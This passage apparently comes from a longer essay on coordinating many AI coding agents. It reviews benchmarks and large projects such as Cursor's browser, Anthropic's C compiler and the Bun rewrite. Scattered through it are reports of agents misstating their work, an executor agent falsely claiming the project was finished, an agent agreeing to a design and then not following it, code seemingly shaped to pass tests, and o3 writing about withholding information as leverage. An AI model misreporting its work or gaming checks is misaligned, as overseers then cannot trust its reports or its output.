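In most tests so far, one main agent divided the job and combined the pieces. Many real codebases have nobody in that role. Several agents work at once on separate tasks, and nobody combines their changes until the merge.

### Two correct changes that fail together

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) illustrates the problem with a service that looks up prices in a database. The code below is a variation on that example. Agent A speeds up reading by saving each price after the first lookup. Agent B, starting from the same version of the program, adds a way to change many prices at once.

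```python
# Agent A's change
saved = {}

def price(item):
    if item not in saved:
        saved[item] = database[item]
    return saved[item]

def set_price(item, amount):
    database[item] = amount
    saved.pop(item, None)      # forget the old price

# Agent B's change, elsewhere in the program
def set_many(new_prices):
    database.update(new_prices)
```

Agent A's tests pass because `set_price` deletes the saved price whenever it changes a price, and agent B's pass because every read in its copy of the program still goes to the database. The two changes touch different lines, so Git merges them without a warning. But suppose a customer looks up tea at 100 pence, and the shop then uses `set_many` to reduce it to 80. The next customer still sees 100. After agent A's change, any code that changes a price must also delete the saved one, but that rule did not exist in agent B's copy. Catching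 the mistake would take a test that reads a price, changes it in bulk and reads it again, and neither agent had a reason to write one.

A merge can also remove one agent's work without reporting a conflict. Git compares both branches with their last common version and treats a deletion like any other change. Suppose agent A merges a new function into the main version. Agent B updates its branch to include the function, then overwrites the whole file with its own older copy. Git cannot distinguish this from a deliberate deletion, so when B merges, the function disappears.

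*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which merging two agents' changes lost some of their work. In the Python library Outlines, one agent added functions for registering text filters while another rewrote a class in the same file and predicted that the changes would combine cleanly. Git reported no conflicts, but the first agent's functions were missing from the result, and the program crashed when it tried to import them. In another case, two agents agreed that a function should load an image, turn it the right way up, crop it and convert its colours. Their changes merged cleanly, but the resulting function did not turn the image.

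### Two agents against one

Khatua and colleagues, at Stanford and SAP, built 652 tasks to measure how often agents fail in this way. The tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. The researchers started from real changes that people had made to these libraries and wrote further features that a team might plausibly want at the same time. Each task pairs two features of about 52 changed lines each. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every group of features to make sure that one program could contain them all. In 77% of the pairs, though, the researchers' separate solutions to the two features conflict.

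Each agent saw only its own feature and worked on its own copy of the code, but it could message the other agent at any time. When both had finished, a program merged their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent had to implement both features.

| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two agents | Difference |
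|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | −42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | −45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | −61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | −38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | −27% |

Across all five models, two agents solved 46% fewer tasks than one, though the paper also gives the loss as 30%, 41% and about 50%, depending on the measure. The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

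The experiment probably overstates the harm to a real project. Khatua and colleagues chose features that overlap, while a sensible manager would try to give agents separate tasks. They also scored the merged program without giving anyone a chance to run the combined tests and repair what failed. They did not time the agents, and two agents with one feature each may well have finished sooner than one agent with two. The experiment measured how often a pair's work needs repair, but whether Brooks's law applies depends on how long the repair takes.

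The researchers also tried larger teams on 46 of the tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if a run counts as a success only when every agent's feature works. If each agent succeeded independently 83% of the time, the rate implied by the two-agent result, all three agents would succeed 57% of the time and all four 47%. If failures came only from clashes between pairs, and each pair had an independent 31% chance of clashing, success would be 32% with three agents and 10% with four. The measured rates lie between these predictions, so extra agents did more harm than extra features alone would explain, but less than expected from Brooks's count of pairs. However, 46 tasks are too few to settle the matter.

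### What the agents told each other

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, with almost no effect on success. On average the models solved 17.1% of the tasks when they could message each other and 17.6% when they could not.

Messages did prevent merge conflicts. When the program used only Git's standard merge, GPT-5 solved 20% of the tasks with messages and 14% without them. But when the program could also keep both agents' lines or call the small model, GPT-5 solved 28% with or without messages. The messages mostly prevented conflicts that simple software could resolve anyway.

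Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they write. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn ran into conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 51% for those that didn't, and the useful messages specified files and line numbers. But agreeing on which lines to edit doesn't settle how the program should behave.

In a task on Jinja, a library for filling in web page templates, both agents had to add an option to a function that groups a list. Agent 1's option, which should have been off by default, made the grouping treat "CA" and "ca" as different. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about who would edit which lines. To avoid a conflict, agent 2 wrote both options into its own copy and told agent 1 that the case-sensitivity option was on by default. Neither agent noticed the error, and the run failed.

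The researchers read 50 failed runs to find out why they failed. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its work, and the other proceeded as if that work would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One reported that it had added two parameters to a function, but the merged code contained only one of them. In the remaining 26%, communication broke down, as when an agent asked its partner to choose between two approaches and got no answer.

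Because the agents worked on separate copies, neither could check what the other claimed to have done. In some successful runs, the agents dealt with this by making very specific agreements, such as assigning each agent an exact range of lines or choosing between two complete plans. Khatua and colleagues found such agreements rare, but take them as a sign that training could make agents coordinate this way reliably.

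### Whether newer models do better

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on later models. The agents work for different people and may not know about each other. Each of the 155 tasks combines a real software issue with a second request that affects the same code. In 85 tasks, one program can satisfy both requests, but the two separate solutions conflict when merged. For example, one person wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants it in descending order, so both agents replace the same line. In the other 70 tasks, the two pieces of code have to share an interface, as when one agent writes a function and the other writes code that uses its result.

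The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests on the 85 tasks it attempted, a mix of the two types. The last column compares token use on conflicting requests with that of a single agent, with more expensive kinds of token weighted more heavily.

| How the agents worked | Success, conflicting requests | Success, shared interface | Tokens, conflicting requests |
|---|---|---|---|
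| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.0 |
| One agent that gives each request to a subagent | 58% | 77% | 1.6 |
| Two agents in turn | 54% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.2 |
| Two at once, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 60% | 1.1 |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.4 |
| Two at once, with messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 1.6 |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's requests | 56% | 83% | 2.7 |

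Opus 4.8's success rate on conflicting requests fell by more than half when agents worked in parallel without a planner. The agents could usually do their own part. In 58% of the failures on these tasks, each agent's change passed its own tests, but no merge of the two changes passed both sets of tests. Even when the agents could run the tests for their own requests, pairs succeeded only 38% of the time, while a single agent with the tests succeeded 98% of the time. In just over half of the failures on the shared-interface tasks, the changes merged cleanly but were inconsistent about a name, a function's arguments or the form of some data.

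Letting agents message each other helped a little. The best setup, with a separate inbox for each agent, reached 32% on conflicting requests and 77% on shared interfaces. On the conflicting requests, it used more than twice as many tokens as a single agent. Pairs did much better when each agent also received the other's request word for word. The agents could have asked each other for that information, so much of the difficulty was in communicating it. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents generally discussed the right topics but read messages late or never, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Some pairs agreed on a correct design but still produced a merge conflict because they used different variable names or quotation marks.

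Having the agents work in turn recovered most of the loss but removed the parallelism. Even then, the second agent sometimes overwrote the first agent's work, in 15% of handovers when it saw only the current files and in 30% when it also saw the edit history. After reading the transcripts, the researchers suggested that agents often mistook their predecessor's edits for failed attempts at their own task.

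Xia, Wu and Park tested a simpler kind of clash on Django, a widely used web framework. A scripted change renamed one of Django's helper functions, gave it a new required argument or changed what it returned, while GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old version. In 105 of 108 runs, the two changes merged without conflict but together failed tests that each had passed alone. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a short message describing the finished change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded. Agents working at the same time would find this hard to match, because they could only describe unfinished plans to each other.

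These results provide no evidence that the gap between one agent and two has narrowed. Pairs solved 54% as many CooperBench tasks as single agents. Opus 4.8 with messages achieved 32% of the single agent's success on conflicting requests and 73% on shared interfaces. But the benchmarks are too different to reveal a trend, since Mediratta and colleagues removed every conflicting pair that an ordinary merge could combine. It is more useful to compare the models within their study. On conflicting requests, three open-weight models, each run in two coding tools, averaged 60% alone and 19% in unaware pairs, much like Opus 4.8. The most plausible way for the gap to close is the training alongside other agents that Brown described at OpenAI, but it is unclear whether any of these models had it.

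### How often changes clash in practice

All these tasks force agents to interfere with each other. To learn how often this happens in ordinary work, Xia, Wu and Park paired real changes people had made to Django and gave each change to an agent. In 834 runs on 417 pairs, there was only one case where the combined code failed a test that both separate versions passed.

This result is encouraging, but the researchers warn that their choice of pairs may have favored it. They kept only pairs whose human versions merged cleanly, and reviewers had approved those versions, so people may have already removed the difficult interactions. The study still suggests that agents rarely break each other's work when somebody has first divided a project into compatible changes.

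It also revealed a testing mistake that other researchers could easily repeat. At first, the changes in many pairs appeared to interfere with each other. The researchers had run each change only on its own task's tests but the merged code on both tasks' tests, so a change that broke the other task's tests by itself looked like a clash between the two. Nearly all the apparent interference disappeared when they ran every version on the same tests.

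Ordinary merge conflicts are much more common. *AgenticFlict* (2026) collected more than 142,000 pull requests (proposed changes) by coding agents on GitHub, simulated merging about 107,000 of them, and found merge conflicts in 27.7%. This rate may include conflicts with people's changes, so it does not measure how often agents' changes conflict with each other. It also leaves out semantic conflicts.

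The study has no human comparison yet, though its researchers plan to add one. Xia, Wu and Park provide a rough one. They paired human-written Django changes that edited the same file, and in a typical batch about 36% of the pairs conflicted. Pairs that share a file are more likely to conflict than pull requests in general, so the higher figure doesn't mean that people's changes conflict more often than agents' do.

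### Output per agent in a larger team

The largest teams in CooperBench had four agents. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) compared teams of 10 and 20, but in an information-sharing game rather than on code. The game divides 100 pieces of information among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents hold. Agents can ask for pieces and send them at no cost, and the researchers told them to maximise the group's total revenue over 20 rounds. Every team consisted of copies of one model from 2025.

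The table shows the number of tasks completed per agent, worked out from each team's total.

| Model | 10 agents | 20 agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.1 | 14.6 | −9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.2 | 10.2 | −23% |
| o3-mini | 10.3 | 9.4 | −9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.4 | 4.1 | −52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.5 | 6.1 | −19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.4 | −13% |
| o3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | +7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.2 | 1.4 | +14% |
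| Program that plays perfectly | 20.4 | 20.0 | −2% |

Output per agent fell for six of the eight models, and the two exceptions were already doing very badly with ten agents. The perfect program's output per agent hardly fell, so the game allows a team of 20 to do nearly twice as much as a team of 10. The models clearly had diminishing returns, but they did not show a slowdown in Brooks's sense, because total output still rose for every model except DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's results varied too much between runs to show whether extra agents did harm.

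Yadav and colleagues report a larger decline in the share of finishable tasks that agents actually submitted, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That comparison is unreliable because the figures for 10 and 20 agents follow different formulas. For all eight models, the 20-agent figure equals total output divided by 400, which is roughly what a perfect team would complete.

The game also bears on Patel's expectation that copies would not pursue their own interests. Teams of o3 completed a third as many tasks as teams of the weaker o3-mini. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage against other copies of itself, although withholding earned it nothing. When the game granted every request automatically, o3 reached 95% of the maximum. A small bonus for sharing nearly tripled its output. Identical weights therefore don't guarantee cooperation,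 but this problem looks much easier to fix than agents' trouble keeping track of each other's code.

### Separate working copies

The most common remedy is to give each agent a separate working copy, which Git calls a worktree. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a careful version. A manager agent first gets the program running and adds empty versions of functions that several workers will need, so that they all start from the same base. It forbids workers to change certain shared files. Each worker tests its change and submits it, and the manager merges it into the main version. If a change causes a conflict, the worker who made it fetches the latest version, resolves the conflict and submits again.

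Giving each agent its own copy of the files stops agents from overwriting each other's work halfway through a job, which was one of the problems in the self-organised teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues tested. But it doesn't make the finished changes compatible. The agents in CooperBench and the parallel agents in the study by Mediratta and colleagues all had separate copies and still failed. The manager's preparation probably matters more than the separate copies, because it settles some of the shared decisions before the agents start.

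Making each worker resolve its own conflicts keeps that work away from the manager but doesn't reduce it. The last of 32 workers to merge has to fit its change to the 31 before it. Across the team, 496 pairs of changes have to be compatible, the same as Brooks's count of pairs in a team of 32.

### Warnings and plans

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) uses a benchmark called NP-Bench to compare two ways of coordinating agents against no coordination. One is a warning system that watches which files agents change and alerts any agent whose work might clash. The other is Muku's own planner, which divides the files among the agents before they begin.

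Muku's planner needs a list of the files each task will change and the interfaces it relies on. It gives every file a single owner, has other agents put their work elsewhere, and merges a change to an interface before the code that depends on it. In nine scripted scenarios, the changes combined successfully in one without coordination, in four with warnings and in all nine with the planner. Muku also simulated up to 32 agents rewriting the same file at once. Without the planner, every merge after the first produced a conflict. Warnings did not help because each one arrived after the agent had made its edit. With the planner, there were no conflicts at any team size.

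The scripted results follow almost directly from the design. Muku wrote the lists of files by hand, and the simulated agents always obeyed the plan, so agents that never touched the same file could not conflict. Real agents might ignore their instructions, or the lists might be wrong.

He therefore also ran a small test with real models. One agent changed an invoice's `amount` field, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in whole cents, while another wrote code that added up invoices. The merged program never worked when the agents had no coordination or received a warning. With the planner, it worked in all 15 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, all 5 with GPT-5-Codex and 3 of 5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a separate test, all five agents that the planner told to stay out of a shared file did so.

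This test doesn't show that planning beats warnings in general, because the planner gave the second agent the exact new field and told it to merge after the first, while the warning said only that a teammate might be editing something. A precise warning might have worked nearly as well. Xia, Wu and Park found that a precise message rescued most runs, and Muku acknowledges that he didn't test a detailed but late warning.

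Keeping agents out of each other's files also fails when a task requires a change to another agent's file, as happened with two libraries in Lyu and colleagues' Lua interpreter. Giving each file one owner could leave more of these changes unmade, unless workers can ask the owner to make them.

The comparison by Mediratta and colleagues is better evidence for planning, because a model wrote the instructions. When one Opus 4.8 agent received both requests and gave each to a subagent, it succeeded on 58% of the conflicting requests, close to the 62% of an agent that did everything alone. The open-weight models' average fell further, from 60% to 46%, but they still did far better than unaware pairs.

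### A shared task log

Agents can also waste effort by doing the same job twice. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) tested a remedy called grite, a log inside the Git repository where agents record the tasks they have started and finished. An agent can also take a temporary lock on a task. Sarkar compared 32 agents working with no coordination, with locks alone, and with both locks and the log.

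Without coordination, 78% of completed tasks repeated a teammate's work. Locks reduced this only to 64%, because a lock stops two agents from working on a task at the same time but doesn't stop one from repeating it later. When the team also used the record, repeated work fell to zero, and the team completed 8.0 different tasks per round instead of 2.3.

Sarkar built grite, and his agents were simple scripts that picked tasks from an abstract list. They wrote no code and used no language model. The zero results largely from a rule that agents skip any task the record marks as finished. Language models may not follow such a rule as well, since the self-organised Princeton teams had a shared list and still made duplicate claims.

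The log is more convincing as a way to store decisions that nobody could find by reading the code. Muku gave agents a choice between two equivalent login modules, only one of which the team had approved. Every agent picked the wrong module when the decision wasn't recorded and the right one when it was. He ran this only five times per model, but the result fits Anderson and colleagues' experience with written lessons.

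### Which remedies reduce the coordination work

A shared log cuts pairwise communication because each agent reads one record instead of asking every other agent. With 32 agents, 496 possible conversations are replaced by 32 agents reading the same log. But a task log records only who is doing what, which is the easiest thing to agree on. With only that log, the default in the Jinja case would still have been wrong, and agent B would still not have known about the saved prices.

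Giving each agent a separate working copy postpones coordination until the merge, but the number of pairs of agents that may need to coordinate stays the same. Warnings don't reduce that number either, because each one is about a particular clash between agents, and a large team would send many. Agents that take turns don't need to talk during the job, but two of them are no faster than one.

Planning replaces the pairwise discussions with one brief per worker, but the planner has to foresee where tasks overlap. A program can compare lists of files almost instantly, but the lists have to be accurate, and in Muku's tests a person wrote them. Mediratta and colleagues doubt that one planner could handle requests from thousands of developers without becoming a bottleneck.

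In Gunther's formula, planning lowers β, the coordination overhead, but may raise α, the serial fraction. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, a team reaches its top speed, about 9 times that of one agent, with 31 agents. If a planner removed β entirely but doubled α to 0.10, the team would need about 85 agents to match that speed. It could never exceed 10 times the speed of one agent, whereas the limit would be 20 if α had stayed at 0.05. Planning therefore helps a large team more when other agents can share more of the planner's work, as in Cursor's tree of planners.

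## Large programs built by many agents in 2026

The controlled tests used at most 32 agents, and most of their jobs took a lone agent less than an hour. Cursor and Anthropic have run teams of 16 to about 2,000 agents on single programs for a few hours to two weeks. The programs were a web browser, a C compiler, a database and a new version of the JavaScript tool Bun. These projects are much closer to the kind Brooks managed, but the people who ran them wanted to see what agents could build and seldom measured how speed changed with team size.

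### Cursor's browser

Cursor announced its browser, FastRender, in January 2026. The engineer Wilson Lin had begun it as a side project the previous November. A browser has many parts that must work together, such as those that lay out the page, draw the text and run scripts. It is also unusually well specified, because public standards define what each part should do. A screenshot shows whether a page has come out right.

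In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes each way he tried to organise the agents. A single agent lost track of what it was doing and kept declaring success too early. He then had an agent list the main tasks and their dependencies, and he started an agent by hand for each task. This produced more code, but the agents had no way to communicate with each other.

Next, Lin gave all agents equal roles and one shared file, where each could see what the others were doing and claim a task. A lock was meant to let only one agent edit the file at a time, but agents held it too long, forgot to release it or edited the file without it. Even when the lock worked, they spent most of their time waiting for it. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin estimated that twenty agents got as much done as two or three. In a later account, he put the equivalent at one to three agents.

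By Amdahl's formula, this estimated speedup of 2 to 3 from twenty agents implies a serial fraction α of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, as if each agent needed the lock for a third to a half of its working time. A hundred agents would then have been hardly faster than twenty. Lin's estimate is only an impression, but it is one of the few figures from these projects that relate output to the number of agents.

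Lin replaced the lock with a rule that any agent could read the file, but an edit would fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but with nobody in charge, the agents chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem or for making a whole feature work.

He then separated the roles. A planner wrote a plan, an executor assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided after each round whether to run another. This resolved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan could not change until the next round. So he merged the planner into the executor and let it run continuously. With so many duties, the executor began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself, and claim that the project was finished.

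The final design is a tree of planners. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can do the same. Workers carry out single tasks on their own copies of the code and communicate only by sending their planner one report when they finish. The report includes any concerns, discoveries and departures from the plan. These reports partly fix the problem Yan described, in which subagents don't share useful discoveries.

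### Removing the single gate

For a time Lin also had an integrator, an agent that checked and merged every change. It quickly became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers' changes had to go through it. He removed it, since the workers could already resolve merge conflicts themselves.

Lin also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, one small mistake, such as a typo, could halt the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and overwrote each other's repairs. When Lin allowed small errors, other agents soon fixed them, and he reports that the error rate stayed low and steady. But the program may be broken at any given moment, so someone has to take a snapshot and repair it before a release. This replaces a delay at every commit with a single serial step at the end, which takes much less time as long as the errors don't pile up.

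The agents also competed for hardware. Each group of several hundred ran on one large machine, and when many of them compiled the program at once, they overloaded its disk. In a later run the agents split the program into many separate packages, which cut compile time, and the system worked several times faster. Parnas's advice about modules therefore also helped in a way Brooks did not discuss, because smaller modules gave the computers less to rebuild.

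The wording of the prompts also affected how many agents had work. Planners produced only a few tasks when Lin asked for "many tasks", but were far more ambitious when he asked for 20 to 100.

### What the browser agents produced

The system ran for about a week without human intervention and wrote more than a million lines of code. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), an interview with the programmer Simon Willison, Lin said that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, with some 300 on each machine. Lin also said that most commits caused no merge conflict, and credited this to planners that gave out tasks with little overlap. The repository had nearly 30,000 commits. Even if all of them came from that week, the average was under 180 an hour, far below the peak of about 1,000 that Lin reports elsewhere.

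Cursor did not publish the cost. Briefly's *Cursor is better at marketing than coding*, a summary of an opinion piece in The Register, gives an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens. At GPT-5.6 Sol's price for cached text, $0.40 per million tokens, that would cost $4 million or more, though Cursor used older models and may have paid less.

The process impressed outsiders more than the browser did. Willison noted that the project's automated checks were failing at first and that its repository had no build instructions. Cursor soon added instructions, and he got a working browser that showed real pages with visible glitches. JavaScript did not work because one agent had switched it off while others were still writing the code that runs it.

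Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, said Cursor's browser was "definitely not a good browser engine" in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. He pointed out that Ladybird and Servo, two browser projects written by people, do much more with about a million lines each. The Software Improvement Group, a firm that measures code quality, called the process extremely impressive but thought the product needed closer scrutiny.

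Critics also objected that Cursor had claimed to build the browser from scratch when the agents had used existing libraries for important parts. One agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, so that it could keep working instead of waiting for the agents who were writing a new one. Human programmers do the same when another team is late. This left the project with two engines and a promise to remove one later. Lin blames his instructions, which didn't specify which libraries the agents had to avoid.

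He also blames his first specification for a more serious mistake. The early version of the browser did not have to run JavaScript, and its architecture could not be extended into a full browser. Adding agents would only have produced more code on the wrong architecture.

*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a comparison with a smaller team. A programmer known as embedding-shapes, irritated by the hype, spent three days directing a single Codex agent to build a browser. The agent wrote 20,000 lines of Rust, while Cursor's agents had written about 1.6 million lines. The browser displays web pages without any outside Rust libraries, although it relies on the operating system to draw text and images. Willison had previously thought that even a basic browser would take millions of lines and an elaborate system of agents.

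Cursor was trying to implement far more of the web's standards than embedding-shapes was, and its system ran on its own, while embedding-shapes guided the agent throughout. Even so, the comparison shows how poorly lines of code measure progress. Cursor's browser is good evidence that hundreds of agents can keep working on one program without progress stopping, but much weaker evidence that they built it faster than a small team would have.

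### Anthropic's C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. The goal was to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000.

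Carlini used no planner and gave the agents no way to message each other. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after that task to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim, and the agent that made it had to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own, submitted the result and deleted the file. A new session then started in that agent's place.

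Cursor's agents had also claimed tasks under locks, with much worse results. This was probably because all twenty agents in Cursor's early design needed the same lock to do anything, while each of Carlini's locks covered a single task and delayed only an agent that wanted that task. Carlini's agents still had frequent merge conflicts, but they could usually resolve them.

For most of the project, the agents divided the work by test. A compiler test is a short program with a known correct result, and existing test suites contain hundreds that don't depend on each other. Each agent picked a different failing test and fixed the compiler until that test passed. The test defined the job and showed when it was done, so the agents had little to discuss. Once the compiler passed 99% of the suite, each agent took a different open-source program, such as Redis or Lua, and worked on getting it to compile.

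Running agents in parallel stopped helping when they had to compile the Linux kernel, which is one enormous program that either starts or doesn't. Every agent ran into the same first bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes, so during that period sixteen agents were no better than one. Brooks had described the same sequential debugging in human projects.

Carlini solved it with GCC, the standard open-source C compiler. Code from two C compilers that follow the same conventions can be linked together, so each can compile part of a kernel. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled those files correctly. If it failed, the bug had to involve one of them, and the agent could move some of the files back to GCC and try again. With 64 suspect files, halving the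 set each time would find a single bad file in six more builds.

Because each agent had a different random set of files, each found different bugs, and all 16 could work at once. At the end, some pairs of files still failed together even though each file worked alone. Finding these pairs took another round of narrowing down, and a set of 64 files contains 2,016 possible pairs.

This is the clearest example in these projects of lowering the serial fraction. The kernel and its bugs stayed the same, and only the testing method changed. The amount of debugging that must happen in sequence therefore depends partly on whether a team can find bugs separately. But Carlini's method needed a correct compiler, GCC, to compare against, and a team writing a new kind of program has no such reference. The 16 agents also kept repeating each other's work until a person noticed the problem and invented the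 solution.

The agents wrote a compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust that can build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, as well as the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom. The compiler still relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because the code it generated for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Even with every optimisation on, the programs it compiles run slower than those GCC compiles with none. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini had to add automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting such changes.

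Chris Lattner, who created the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) quotes him comparing it to "a competent textbook implementation", the kind that a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He also thought some design choices were aimed at passing the tests, where a person would have built more general abstractions. Letting tests divide the work has this drawback because agents that each repair one failing test have no reason to ask whether the repairs add up to a good design. Carlini did assign one agent to critique the design and another to remove duplicate code, which may have limited the problem.

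Carlini did not try the job with one agent or with four, so his project does not show how much the extra copies sped it up. When he tried earlier models, the previous Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that could not compile any large project. Compiling Linux therefore depended heavily on the model, whatever the number of copies.

### Cursor's rebuilding of SQLite

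Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, admits that the browser "fell far short of polished software". By July his team had redesigned the system, and he tested the new version on a job that the old one had struggled with. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, in Rust from its 835 pages of documentation. The old and new swarms used the same models and had four hours each. Lin scored them on database queries that the agents did not know about.

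The new swarm did better than the old one with all four combinations of models that Lin tried. After four hours, the new swarm scored between 73% and 85%, and the old one scored between 11% and 77%. All four of the new swarm's runs later reached 100%. The difference was largest when Grok 4.5 filled every role.

| Grok 4.5 run | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
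| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 before Lin paused the run | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Rust packages created | 54 | 9 |
| Test score at four hours | none, because Lin paused the run | 80% |

The old swarm had about one conflict for every commit, and the rate of conflicts was rising when Lin stopped it. In the worst file, 1,173 agents had made changes. The swarm also had what Lin calls split-brain design, in which two planners with no information about each other build the same thing in different ways. Three of its 54 packages were for SQL, the database query language. The new swarm settled on nine packages early and never added another.

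Conflicts fell partly because commits were less frequent. If the new run kept up its early pace, it made about 2,000 commits in four hours, with fewer than one conflict for every two commits. The rate per commit therefore fell by at least half, a much smaller improvement than the drop from 70,000 to 1,000 conflicts suggests.

Cursor also wrote its own version control system, because Git's locks could not handle so many agents. Lin reports that the new system has peaked at about 1,000 commits a second, compared with 1,000 an hour for the browser. His team built several of its coordination rules into this system, because every change passes through it and collisions show up there first. In the SQLite runs he describes, the old Grok run averaged about nine commits a second and the new one about eight a minute, but the new run built the better database.

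The better-organised swarm also wrote much less code. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own cheaper model, as the workers, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old swarm wrote 64,305 lines for its database engine and the new one wrote 9,908. McKinney had found that code written by agents always ends up bloated. This result suggests that in a large team some of the bloat comes from agents repeating each other's work, and that better coordination can remove it.

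Costs ranged from $1,339 to $10,565, depending mostly on which model the workers ran. GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373, while Composer workers under an Opus 4.8 planner cost $411, and Lin found the quality similar. In the cheaper run, the planner produced only a small share of the tokens but accounted for about two-thirds of the bill. Lin concludes that a large job needs a top model for only a few steps, such as dividing up the work and making design decisions. Cheap subagents had done much worse in the tests by Lyu and colleagues. Very detailed instructions from Cursor's planners may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this.

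Lin also planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but it fell into "runaway spirals" that he had not seen with other models. He thinks it responds more strongly to the literal wording of instructions, and he had no time to adjust them. A design that coordinates copies of one model well may therefore need retuning for another.

Of these projects, only the SQLite test kept the job and the models the same while changing how the agents were organised. It shows that coordination overhead, the β in Gunther's formula, depends heavily on how a team is set up. The old Grok swarm looks like a team far beyond its best size, because adding work to it mostly added conflicts. But Lin changed the design, not the number of agents, so the best size for either version is unknown. He also chose a task on which the old system was known to do badly, so the improvement may be smaller on other tasks.

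### The translation of Bun

Bun runs and packages JavaScript programs, and developers download it over 22 million times a month. Its team wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, so they kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler catches many such errors. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

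Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to write each Zig pattern in Rust, and put the rules in a guide for all agents. Another set of agents recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 agents ran in 16 groups that worked independently. In each group, one agent wrote the code, two looked for mistakes and one corrected them.

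Two minutes into the full run, the agents were undoing each other's changes. They shared a working copy, and one agent had used a Git command that sets aside all uncommitted work, including everyone else's. Sumner forbade all such commands. A separate copy for each agent would have filled the disk, so he used four copies, with 16 agents on each. He later found that one slow search command could freeze the machine's disk for minutes.

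Writing the code was a small part of the project. Commits between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. on 4 May added about 760,000 lines, but "Absolutely none of it worked yet." Before the agents could get it to compile, they had to move code around, because Sumner wanted about a hundred packages and many parts of the program had circular dependencies. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. These worked well as a list of tasks because the agents could sort them by package and file. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents worked through them in about 12 hours.

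Getting the tests to pass took longer. In the first full automated run, 972 test files failed. Two days later only 23 still failed, but the agents needed another day and a half to get every test passing on Linux, and longer still on Windows. Extra agents help least with these last failures, because there are fewer files than agents and the remaining bugs are probably the hardest.

Sumner merged the translation after 11 days. Bun's post gives the cost as about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The agents had not skipped or deleted any of the tests, which number about 60,000 on Linux. Users later found 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, but Rust's `debug_assert!` leaves that code out of the finished program, so a step in one feature silently stopped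 happening. Mistakes like this don't depend on the number of agents, since a lone translator could have made them too.

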